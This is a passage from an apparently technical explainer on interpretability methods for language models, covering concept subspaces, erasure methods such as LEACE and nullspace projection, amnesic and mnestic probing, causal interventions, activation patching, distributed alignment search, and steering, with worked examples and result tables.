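Ideal retention would equal the accuracy of a classifier on the full activation, though the classifiers on the subspaces did slightly better. Ideal leakage would equal the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender.

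Logistic regression and LEACE each found a single direction that predicts gender almost perfectly. The rest of the activation still predicted gender almost perfectly when the logistic regression direction was excluded, but only a little better than guessing when the LEACE direction was excluded. The two directions are therefore different, although each contains all the information about gender that a linear classifier could find in the activation.

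This is possible because the activations contain the same information more than once. Suppose two coordinates are both about +1 for women and −1 for men, each with a little noise of its own. Either coordinate is enough to predict gender, and so is their sum. If we take the first coordinate as the gender direction, the second still contains gender, so leakage is high. If we take the sum, the remainder is the difference between the coordinates, in which gender cancels out. A probe is trained only to separate the classes, so it will give more weight to whichever coordinate is less noisy. Even slightly unequal weights leave some gender in the remainder, and a new classifier can detect it if the noise is small enough.

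A paper that reports "the deception direction" has therefore usually found one of possibly many directions from which deception can be read. A second paper that reports a direction at a wide angle to the first may still agree with it about the model, and may have studied the same concept. Noël's experiment showed that the direction for evaluation awareness changes with the wording of the prompts, whereas here the texts were the same and only the method changed. Angles between concepts, like the one Klein measured between the directions for service and food, may also depend on the method. Naowarat and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions about a concept's geometry only from a subspace with both high retention and low leakage.

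Methods can also differ in how they define the concept. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares two ways of finding a subspace for the language of a math problem. One uses the average activation for each language across all problems. The other uses the change in each problem's activation when the problem is translated. The first treats language as a fixed offset and the second as a change that recurs across problems, and neither is obviously the right definition.

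Whether two concepts look separate can depend on which one we start from. A classifier could not usefully predict profession, which had 28 possible values, from the gender direction in BERT. But from the profession subspace that logistic regression found, a classifier could predict gender with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for guessing. One direction has little room for information about 28 professions, while a subspace with many dimensions can easily include some information about gender.

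Some concepts may not fit into a small subspace. Naowarat and colleagues looked for a speaker subspace in HuBERT, another speech model, and tested it on speakers they hadn't used to find it. Even with 1,172 speakers to learn from, a 40-dimensional subspace had a retention of 60.9%, compared with 80.0% for the full activation, and a leakage of 39.7%. Increasing the subspace to 700 of the model's 768 dimensions raised retention to 79.0% and lowered leakage to 3.7%. But a classifier could then identify phones from the speaker subspace with an error rate of 13.9%, almost as low as the 12.2% for the full activation.

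## Removing a concept and watching what the model loses

None of these measurements shows whether the model uses a concept. To test this, researchers can delete the concept from the activations and see whether the model's output gets worse. This is a practical version of Harding's test for use, with only a few of the checks the ideal version would need.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, gave the method its name and its usual controls. It has four steps:

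1. Train a linear probe for the property. If the probe does no better than guessing, a linear method has nothing to erase.
2. Erase the property by changing the activations until a newly trained probe can't beat the most common label. Then pass the changed activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it still does its task.
3. Erase the same number of random directions from the original activations. Almost any damage makes a model worse, so only a larger loss than this one is evidence of use.
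4. Add the correct labels for the property (the gold labels) to the erased activations and retrain the output layer. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

### Three ways to erase a property

The basic operation is a projection, which removes the part of an activation *h* that lies along some direction *w*. If *w* has length 1, the result is *h − (h·w)w*. For example, if *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (2, 1), then *h·w* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The part of *h* along *w* is therefore 2*w*, or (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). A second activation, (3.8, 3.4), extends 5 units along *w* and also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only along the erased direction, so later parts of the model receive the same vector for both.

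Erasers differ mainly in how they choose which directions to remove. Iterative nullspace projection, the method of *Null It Out* (2020), takes them from probes. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects out the classifier's directions, and repeats on what remains until a new classifier can't beat guessing. One round is rarely enough because several directions often carry some of the same information, like the two gender coordinates in the earlier example.

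Mean projection removes the direction between the average activations of the two classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such projection stopped linear classifiers from detecting gender in word vectors, while nullspace projection needed 10 to 15. Nullspace projection also changed the vectors' scores on some other tests more than mean projection did. The researchers got the same changes by adding random projections to mean projection, so the extra rounds of nullspace projection seem to act largely like random damage.

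*LEACE* (2023) proves that a constant guess achieves as low a loss as any linear classifier exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear score's average over a class equals the score of the class's average activation, so if the class averages are equal, no linear score can be higher for one class on average. Based on this result, the LEACE method makes the class averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions in which the class averages differ, and then undoes the rescaling. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, whereas twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the tags somewhat decodable.

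LEACE's guarantee applies to the data used to fit the eraser, and only to linear classifiers. Suppose one class has the values −1 and +1 equally often along some direction, and the other always has 0. Both classes average 0, so LEACE would not change these values, but squaring them identifies the class every time.

### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues applied nullspace projection to BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT's accuracy before any erasure was about 94%. The table gives all accuracies in percent.

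| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word prediction after erasure | After random erasure | With gold labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
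| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing the 12 coarse parts of speech from BERT's activations lowered its word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65%. Retraining with the gold part-of-speech labels added raised accuracy above its original level, though this also improves the intact model by 3 to 4 points. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative because it involved erasing 738 of 768 directions, which destroys nearly everything whichever directions are chosen.

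Probes identified phrase boundaries from the activations with about 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet erasing the boundaries did not hurt word prediction, which improved slightly. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss from erasure was 0.09, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

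In a second experiment, BERT had to guess hidden words from their context. Erasing coarse part of speech hurt accuracy much more for some kinds of words than for others. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". One would expect these mistakes from a model that has lost part-of-speech information, so they are better evidence than the overall drop in accuracy.

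### The same property with different erasers

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with all three erasers. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, in percent. The figures in brackets give its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

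| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Nullspace projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For coarse part of speech, the loss was about 21 points with nullspace projection, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. For the other two properties, random erasure did more damage than nullspace projection, so by Elazar and colleagues' criterion those results are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. Mean projection and LEACE did much more damage than random erasure in every case.

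These differences arise more from what else the erasers remove than from how completely they erase coarse part of speech. Nullspace projection did not erase it more completely than the other methods did. New probes reached 34% accuracy after nullspace projection, 24% after mean projection and 26% after LEACE, compared with 32% for guessing the most common tag. Results can also differ for the same eraser. With nullspace projection, Elazar and colleagues found a loss of 32 points and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found 21, partly because the method depends on random starting values. The newer figures also come from single runs.

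The choice of eraser also affects where a property seems to matter. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment layer by layer, erasing with nullspace projection did the most damage at BERT's layer 6, while erasing with LEACE did the most at layer 11.

A "degree of use" therefore depends on both the concept and the eraser. The statement "BERT relies on part of speech to a degree of 4 points" is incomplete because it omits the eraser. A complete version is "BERT loses 4 points when LEACE erases coarse part of speech from its last layer." LEACE's figure is the least likely of the three to include damage to other information, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate, because the model may still be able to use what LEACE leaves behind.

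### When the eraser removes a correlated property

If threatening messages contain more swearing, a probe for swearing may also give some weight to features that represent threat. Erasing the probe's direction then removes some of the model's information about threat. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the features for swearing are enough to classify every message correctly. The proof applies to classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes, where a correlated feature can widen the gap.

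Kumar and colleagues also ran nullspace projection on classifiers that didn't use the concept being erased. One of these classifiers judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Its training examples all had the same value for this concept, so it had no reason to learn about negation. Erasing negation should have left its accuracy unchanged, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. An experimenter following the amnesic method would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

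Random directions are a poor control for this problem because they are unlikely to line up with the correlated property. Mean projection and LEACE don't avoid the problem either, because the difference between two class averages includes everything else that differs between the classes, as in Klein's restaurant reviews. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. If a concept and a task are correlated, an eraser that equalizes the concept's class averages must either remove all linear information about the task or leave the concept linearly readable among examples with the same task label.

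Suppose 90% of messages with swearing are threats, but only 10% of messages without it are. If threats score 1 and harmless messages score 0, the average score is 0.9 with swearing and 0.1 without. An eraser could equalize these averages by subtracting 0.8 from the score of every message with swearing. Threats then score 0.2 with swearing and 1 without, so a threat's score now shows whether it contains swearing. The gap between a threat with swearing and a harmless message without it has also shrunk from 1 to 0.2. A model that relied only on this score to detect threats would do worse, even though it never used swearing.

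Researchers can reduce the problem by fitting the eraser on data in which the task and the concept are uncorrelated. When Kumar and colleagues did this in their experiment on contradictions, accuracy didn't collapse. They also recommend trying the eraser on a classifier that is known not to use the concept. Researchers can also test the model on a task that shouldn't need the concept. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to erase syntax from translation models and found that word-by-word translation of content words, which doesn't require syntax, became only slightly worse.

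He and colleagues changed LEACE so that it removes only the differences between examples with the same task label. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The modified version avoided most of the loss in linear task performance that ordinary LEACE caused, so in this case most of that loss came from the correlation between the lung condition and the tube.

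### Nonlinear remnants

A linear eraser can also remove too little. In the experiments on word vectors, a nonlinear classifier could still predict gender with 82% accuracy after mean projection and 85% after nullspace projection, although linear classifiers did little better than chance.

The BERT results suggest that such remnants can matter even if only a linear layer follows. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) assume the opposite in their experiments in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*. After LEACE had erased coarse part of speech, BERT still gave the right word 90% of the time. A word usually determines its part of speech, so one could recover most of the tags by looking up BERT's highest-scoring word in a dictionary. This doesn't contradict LEACE's guarantee, because choosing the highest of thousands of linear scores is not a linear operation. The loss of 4 points is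 therefore not the loss BERT would suffer if it had no information about part of speech.

Nonlinear erasers exist, but stronger erasure can remove other information too. With the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), keeping fewer dimensions of the activations makes a concept harder to recover but makes this loss more likely. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without destroying other information.

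Another response is to accept that some of the concept remains and treat the loss as a minimum. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a physics model, interprets losses from LEACE this way when nonlinear layers follow the erasure. It compares each loss with those from 999 matched random erasers, and accepts an erasure of a categorical property as complete only if a new linear probe's accuracy is at most 0.02 above chance. But a loss is a minimum only if the eraser hasn't also removed something else the model needs, which could easily happen if another property is correlated with the erased one.

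### Redundant copies

Linear copies of a concept can also survive erasure. *Beyond Accuracy* tried to erase which of eleven languages a math problem was written in by projecting out ten-dimensional subspaces. Probes trained after the erasure still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy, even though the accuracy of a probe trained beforehand fell to between 24% and 36% in three of four models. A drop in the old probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

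Erasing more directions doesn't guarantee a more complete erasure either. Cho and colleagues tried to erase from five models the information about whether an answer was correct. Removing a single direction with RLACE brought the AUROC to about 0.5, which is chance level, but 32 rounds of nullspace projection left it between 0.58 and 0.75.

Rozanova and colleagues show that redundancy can make the results of erasing a concept very misleading. They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs that differ in a single noun. "Laura has a dog" follows from "Laura has a poodle", but "Laura has no dog" doesn't follow from "Laura has no poodle". The answer depends on how the nouns are related and whether the context reverses the inference. One model was right about 80% of the time, and probes could read both properties from its activations. Yet erasing either or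 both properties changed its accuracy by no more than 0.3 points.

Rozanova and colleagues then erased the correct answer. Probe accuracy for the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. In another version of the model, it fell by 16.5 points. A model must use information about the answer to answer correctly, so a small loss in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model hardly uses the erased information. They suggest that the erasure removed too few directions from activations that contain the same information many times over.

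### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues therefore tried the reverse, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps the directions found by nullspace projection and deletes everything else. In the worked example, it would keep (1.2, 1.6) and discard (0.8, −0.6). They then added the directions found in each round and watched how quickly the model's accuracy recovered.

Accuracy rose sharply with the first directions for the answer or for the two properties combined, and almost as fast with directions for the relation between the nouns. Directions for the context did little better than random ones. This result is more informative than the amnesic one because it distinguishes between properties whose erasure had made no difference.

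Mnestic probing, however, shows whether a small set of directions contains enough for the model to do its task, not whether the intact model depends on them. A probe's directions may also carry correlated properties, which mnestic probing would keep. Accuracy has to return to normal as more directions are restored, so only the speed of recovery is informative, and only in comparison with random directions. One random comparison isn't enough, because in some draws as few as three random directions restored the model's original accuracy, while other draws left it far lower.

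### Later layers that recover or compensate

When an experimenter erases a property from one layer, later layers may be able to recompute it from the information that remains. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

*LEACE* erases a property at every layer, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. The researcher works up from the first layer, fitting each eraser to the activations left by the earlier erasures. In the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, scrubbing part of speech raised the average prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.62. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.16, which is worse than predicting words from their overall frequency (2.90). The increase under scrubbing is therefore good evidence that the model uses part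 of speech, but its size depends on the eraser.

Later layers can also make up for a loss without recovering the property. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, causes another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of this compensation to the step that rescales activations before the output. When an attention head, a unit within such a layer, was disabled, rescaling made up for around 30% of the lost direct effect on average.

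In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensation already happens in the intact model. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two main neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Many other neurons counteracted them, roughly in proportion to the strength of the main neurons' signal. Suppose the main neuron adds 5 points to the margin for the right answer, and other neurons subtract 2 in response. Removing the main neuron removes both effects, so the margin falls by only 3 points.

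The figure of 3 correctly measures what the model loses, but understates what the neuron contributes directly. Ahmad and colleagues recommend changing the signal by several amounts instead of only deleting it, so that the counterweight's response appears as a line. Their experiments concern neurons, but a counterweight could also hide part of the effect of erasing a concept.

### Claims that a loss supports

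The LEACE result for coarse part of speech supports the claim that BERT's last step makes some use of linearly encoded part of speech, or of something closely correlated with it. The result can't be used to rank properties by importance. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank them even from their own results, because erasing different properties removes different amounts of the activations.

A larger loss isn't always clearer evidence. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) used LEACE to erase information about the spoken words from two models that process speech, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.3% on every task. In one of the models, random erasure lowered accuracy by only 4 points on classifying news and 1.5 on judging sentiment, so the directions LEACE erased clearly matter. But guessing whether a sentence is positive or negative would be right about half the time, so an accuracy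 near zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers. We can learn little from it about how they use the words when they work normally. Random erasure also did noticeable damage on a task about emotions, so a loss there is weak evidence about any particular concept.

If the rest of the model isn't run after the erasure, the experiment tests only whether the concept can still be decoded. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) carefully describes such a result as reduced linear accessibility and "not absence of semantic information".

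### Claims that the absence of a loss supports

When erasure does no harm, the model can do that task without the information the eraser removed from that layer. Erasing phrase boundaries did no harm in BERT's last layer when the word was visible. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, erasing the ends of phrases from the last layer lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. Erasing phrase boundaries had the largest effect in the middle layers. The original result is correct, but it would be false to say in general that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries.

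The claim that a model doesn't use a concept is stronger if the same experiment can detect a loss when there should be one. Researchers can check this by erasing something the model must need, such as the answer to the task. If erasing it makes no difference either, as in one of Rozanova and colleagues' models, the experiment can't show that the model doesn't use the concept.

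## Changing the encoded value and watching what the model does

Erasing a property such as the subject's grammatical number can leave the model with an activation that no sentence would produce, since every subject in English is either singular or plural. A counterfactual intervention instead changes the property to another value it could have had. For example, a researcher can keep the sentence "The boy with the keys locks the door" unchanged, edit the model's activations so that they encode a plural subject, and check whether the model now prefers "lock". If the model uses the subject's number, it should make this mistake, which is a more specific prediction than a general loss of accuracy.

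The idea is older than today's language models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment on an LSTM, an earlier type of network, in which researchers trained a probe for grammatical number and then tried to influence the model's behavior by altering the activation pattern the probe had found.

### Making "boy" read as plural

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared six ways of changing or erasing BERT's encoding of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They hid the verb in Wikipedia sentences and intervened on the activation at the blank.

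Two of the methods, nullspace projection and RLACE, erase the encoded value. A third, AlterRep, uses the same linear classifiers as nullspace projection but moves the activation to the other side of the boundary between singular and plural. In the worked example of a projection, the activation (2, 1) extended 2 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and erasing that part left (0.8, −0.6). Moving the activation to −2 units along the direction instead gives (−0.4, −2.2). A classifier with its boundary at zero would now output the opposite value, and the part of the activation at right angles to the direction is unchanged.

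The other three methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, are gradient-based. They train a nonlinear probe, then adjust the activation to raise the probability the probe assigns to the new value. They keep the change small by limiting how far each number in the activation can move.

### Completeness, intervention selectivity and reliability

If the verb doesn't change after such an intervention, the model may not use the encoded number, or the intervention may have failed to change it. Canby and colleagues therefore score the intervention separately from its effect on the model. They train validation probes on sentences not used to build the intervention. One probe predicts the subject's number, and another predicts the number of a different noun just before the verb, such as "keys", which shouldn't affect the verb.

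Completeness measures how close the reading of the target property is to the intended one:

*completeness = 1 − δ(reading after, intended reading)*

Here *δ* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the intervention. The intended probabilities are 1 for plural and 0 for singular, so *δ* is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1, and completeness is 0.9.

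Intervention selectivity measures how little the reading of an untargeted property moves:

*intervention selectivity = 1 − δ(reading after, reading before) / m*

The constant *m* is the largest change possible from the starting point. If the reading for "keys" moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3), *δ* is again 0.1. The furthest it could have moved is to (0, 1), so *m* is 0.8 and intervention selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 0.875.

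Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.9 × 0.875 / (0.9 + 0.875), or about 0.887. An ordinary average would be almost the same here, but it would be noticeably higher if one score were much lower than the other. For example, an intervention that does nothing has perfect intervention selectivity and a completeness near 0, so its ordinary average is about 0.5 but its harmonic mean is nearly 0.

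### Which interventions did what they were meant to

The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that made it most reliable.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, changes the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
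| PGD | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Nullspace projection | Linear, erases the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erases the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger interventions were more complete but disturbed the other noun more. AlterRep had the best balance and the clearest effect on behavior. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but at most strengths of AlterRep its accuracy fell almost to zero. A model that had merely lost the information would still be right about half the time by guessing.

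The ranking was different in earlier layers. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in the earlier layers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives a reason to expect this. A classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by its last layer, but not in earlier layers.

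The low scores for erasers are good evidence that erasure produces activations unlike those from real inputs, but weaker evidence that number survives the erasure. Canby and colleagues count an erasure as complete if the validation probe gives every value the same probability. But the probe was not trained on activations without number, and its output for them may be arbitrary. If it gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every sentence after erasure, its output contains no information about number, yet the formula for erasers gives a completeness of only 0.2. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and attribute it to the idea of a "nullified" activation, which matches no real input. Retraining a probe after erasure, as in amnesic probing, tests more directly whether number survives.

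Intervention selectivity also covers only the properties that someone measures, and this experiment measured only the number of one other noun. AlterRep might disturb tense or topic without affecting its score. The last layer poses another problem because, at the blank, the subject's number nearly always matches the number of the verb that BERT is about to produce. Changing the activation there may change the choice of verb directly, in which case the experiment gives little evidence about how BERT represents "boy".

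This difficulty is greater in a follow-up, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026), which tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its method, HDMI, drops the probe that guides the intervention and instead changes the last layer's activation in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" relative to "is". On the same collection of Wikipedia sentences, HDMI's reliability for Llama was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM. These scores come from validation probes, so they show that pushing the output towards "are" also makes the probes classify the subject as plural. But because HDMI works by raising the score for "are", a switch to "are" is not evidence that the model uses the subject's number to choose verbs.

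The follow-up also shows how much the ranking depends on the property. Khorasani and colleagues tested ten other grammatical tasks. On one with a gap in the sentence and a prepositional phrase, FGSM had a completeness of 0.98 in Llama but an intervention selectivity of 0.05, for a reliability of 0.10. On a related task, where the gap is the subject, FGSM scored 0.96 and HDMI scored 0.63. The untargeted property in these tasks was the kind of preposition near the verb. Many intervention selectivity scores are exactly 1, perhaps because prepositions hardly vary in some tasks, so there is little to disturb.

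### Swapping activations between two inputs

Researchers can also take the new value from another input instead of constructing it. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the model on one text, store some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes a second text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If inserting an activation from the first makes the model complete the second with "Paris", that activation evidently matters for recalling where a landmark is.

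With a more detailed hypothesis, one can compare the model with an algorithm step by step. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task in which a network sees two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The network might solve this by checking each pair separately and then comparing the results. To test this:

1. Run the network on A A B C. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".
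2. Run it on A B C C, where the first pair doesn't match, and store the part of the activation that supposedly encodes this.
3. Insert that part into the run on A A B C.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's. If the algorithm is told that the first pair doesn't match, then neither pair does, and it answers "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree, is a graded measure of how well the algorithm describes the network. Guessing would score about 50% on this task, so a network that scores 75% is about halfway between no fit and a perfect fit.

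Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns from data which part of the activation to swap. It rotates the activation space so that a fixed number of the new coordinates, perhaps just one, hold the variable of interest. It then swaps those coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, and the score is how often they match on new examples. Because the search uses the network's outputs, it looks for directions that affect behavior, while a probe looks for directions that predict a label.

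A swap can also change more than the researcher intended. The 2024 benchmark RAVEL tests whether interchange interventions change the target property and leave the others unchanged, much as Canby and colleagues do when evaluating their methods. Canby and colleagues point out that interchange intervention methods train on pairs of inputs that differ in only one property, and that probe-based methods don't need such pairs.

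### Dormant pathways

A swap can produce exactly the predicted behavior through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns the input *x* into the activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so only the third carries the input to the output.

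Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace its value along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates with the value from a run on 5. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The direction mixes the first coordinate, which differs between the runs, with the second, which doesn't, so the swap adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if we had replaced its input, although the third coordinate still holds 1.

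Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with something like "John gave some milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", and earlier research had shown that the model relies on information about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information in two places. One was inside an MLP layer, a component that processes each token separately and that had seemed to contribute little to this task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to. They swapped the values along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A 100% fall means the model has no preference on average, and a larger fall means it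 tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference, MLP layer | Fall in preference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction, without the part that later steps ignore | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP layer, one direction seemed to account for nearly half of the preference, yet swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that later steps ignore also eliminated most of its effect, which should not have happened if the direction worked as it appeared to. In the residual stream, the direction passed both checks. These checks take little compute, and a claim based on a subspace in an MLP layer is weak without them.

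It is less clear whether "illusion" is the right word. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the tiny network's coordinates can make the supposedly misleading direction the one that carries the signal. The network would then contain two pathways that normally cancel out, and the swap would disturb only one of them. They reply that in a real model the rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They also consider it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains two pathways that cancel exactly.

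The same mathematics helps explain why editing a fact in a model's weights can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so an edit can also work through a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where a model stores a fact.

### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

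Distributed alignment search assumes that a rotation is enough to separate the variable from everything else. Some concepts may be encoded nonlinearly, and finding them would require a more flexible map. But Sutter and colleagues prove that if nothing limits the map, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, so a perfect alignment wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses.

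One assumption, shared with Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes, is that different inputs always produce different activations. Another is that every possible output can result from some activation at each layer. Roughly speaking, an unlimited map can then identify the input from the activation, work out the algorithm's answer after the swap itself, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer.

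The experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because they show that an ordinary training procedure can find such maps. On the task with two pairs, the variables had seemed much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in the first when rotations were used. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences like those about Mary and John. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy even on randomly initialized models, which had not been trained on any text.

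One reply is that a good map should also work on new inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But in their experiments they measured accuracy on held-out examples, so testing on new data of the same kind is not a sufficient check. Testing on quite different sentences would be more demanding.

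Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the language models, these came close to a perfect fit only after full training, and their accuracy rose with the model's ability to do the task, as it should for a useful measure. But Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that when there are more concepts than dimensions, activations can be linear mixtures of concepts even though no linear method can recover each one. A low score with a linear map may therefore mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the encoding is too complicated for the map.

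Probes have the same trade-off, and the same remedies help. A score of 95% means much more if the map was a rotation and a random network scored 50% than if the map was a deep network and a random network also scored 95%. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. The simplest map that reaches a given accuracy may therefore be more informative than the accuracy of one powerful map.

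### Steering as evidence

If steering with a "hostile" direction makes a model's answers hostile, the direction can produce hostility. This doesn't show that the direction is active when the model is hostile without steering. For example, changing the second coordinate of the tiny network strongly affects the output, but that coordinate is always 0 in normal operation.

The direction's name may be wrong too. A direction that makes answers hostile might instead encode swearing, short sentences or a fictional villain. According to *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering can also seem to repair a model's reasoning when it only changes how often the model gives each label. For example, if a model answers "no" too often when asked whether a conclusion follows from some premises, a direction that only makes "yes" more likely will correct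 many of its mistakes. To detect this, we can check whether the model also starts answering "yes" when the conclusion doesn't follow.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature that responds to only one concept also changes only that concept. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By the usual measures, most features responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over roughly ten features.

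For each value of a concept, such as "news", Mueller and colleagues then steered with the feature that correlated best with it. A probe on the last layer recorded the changes in all four concepts. Steering generally raised the intended concept but often moved unrelated ones too. Their version of intervention selectivity divides the intended change by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts, so it has no upper limit. With one common type of autoencoder, it averaged 0.29 for Pythia. Steering towards "news" can affect seven values of the other three concepts, so a score of 0.29 would mean that those seven moved, on average, about half as much as "news" did. The best type of autoencoder averaged 0.84 for the same model. A few features were much more selective than the average.

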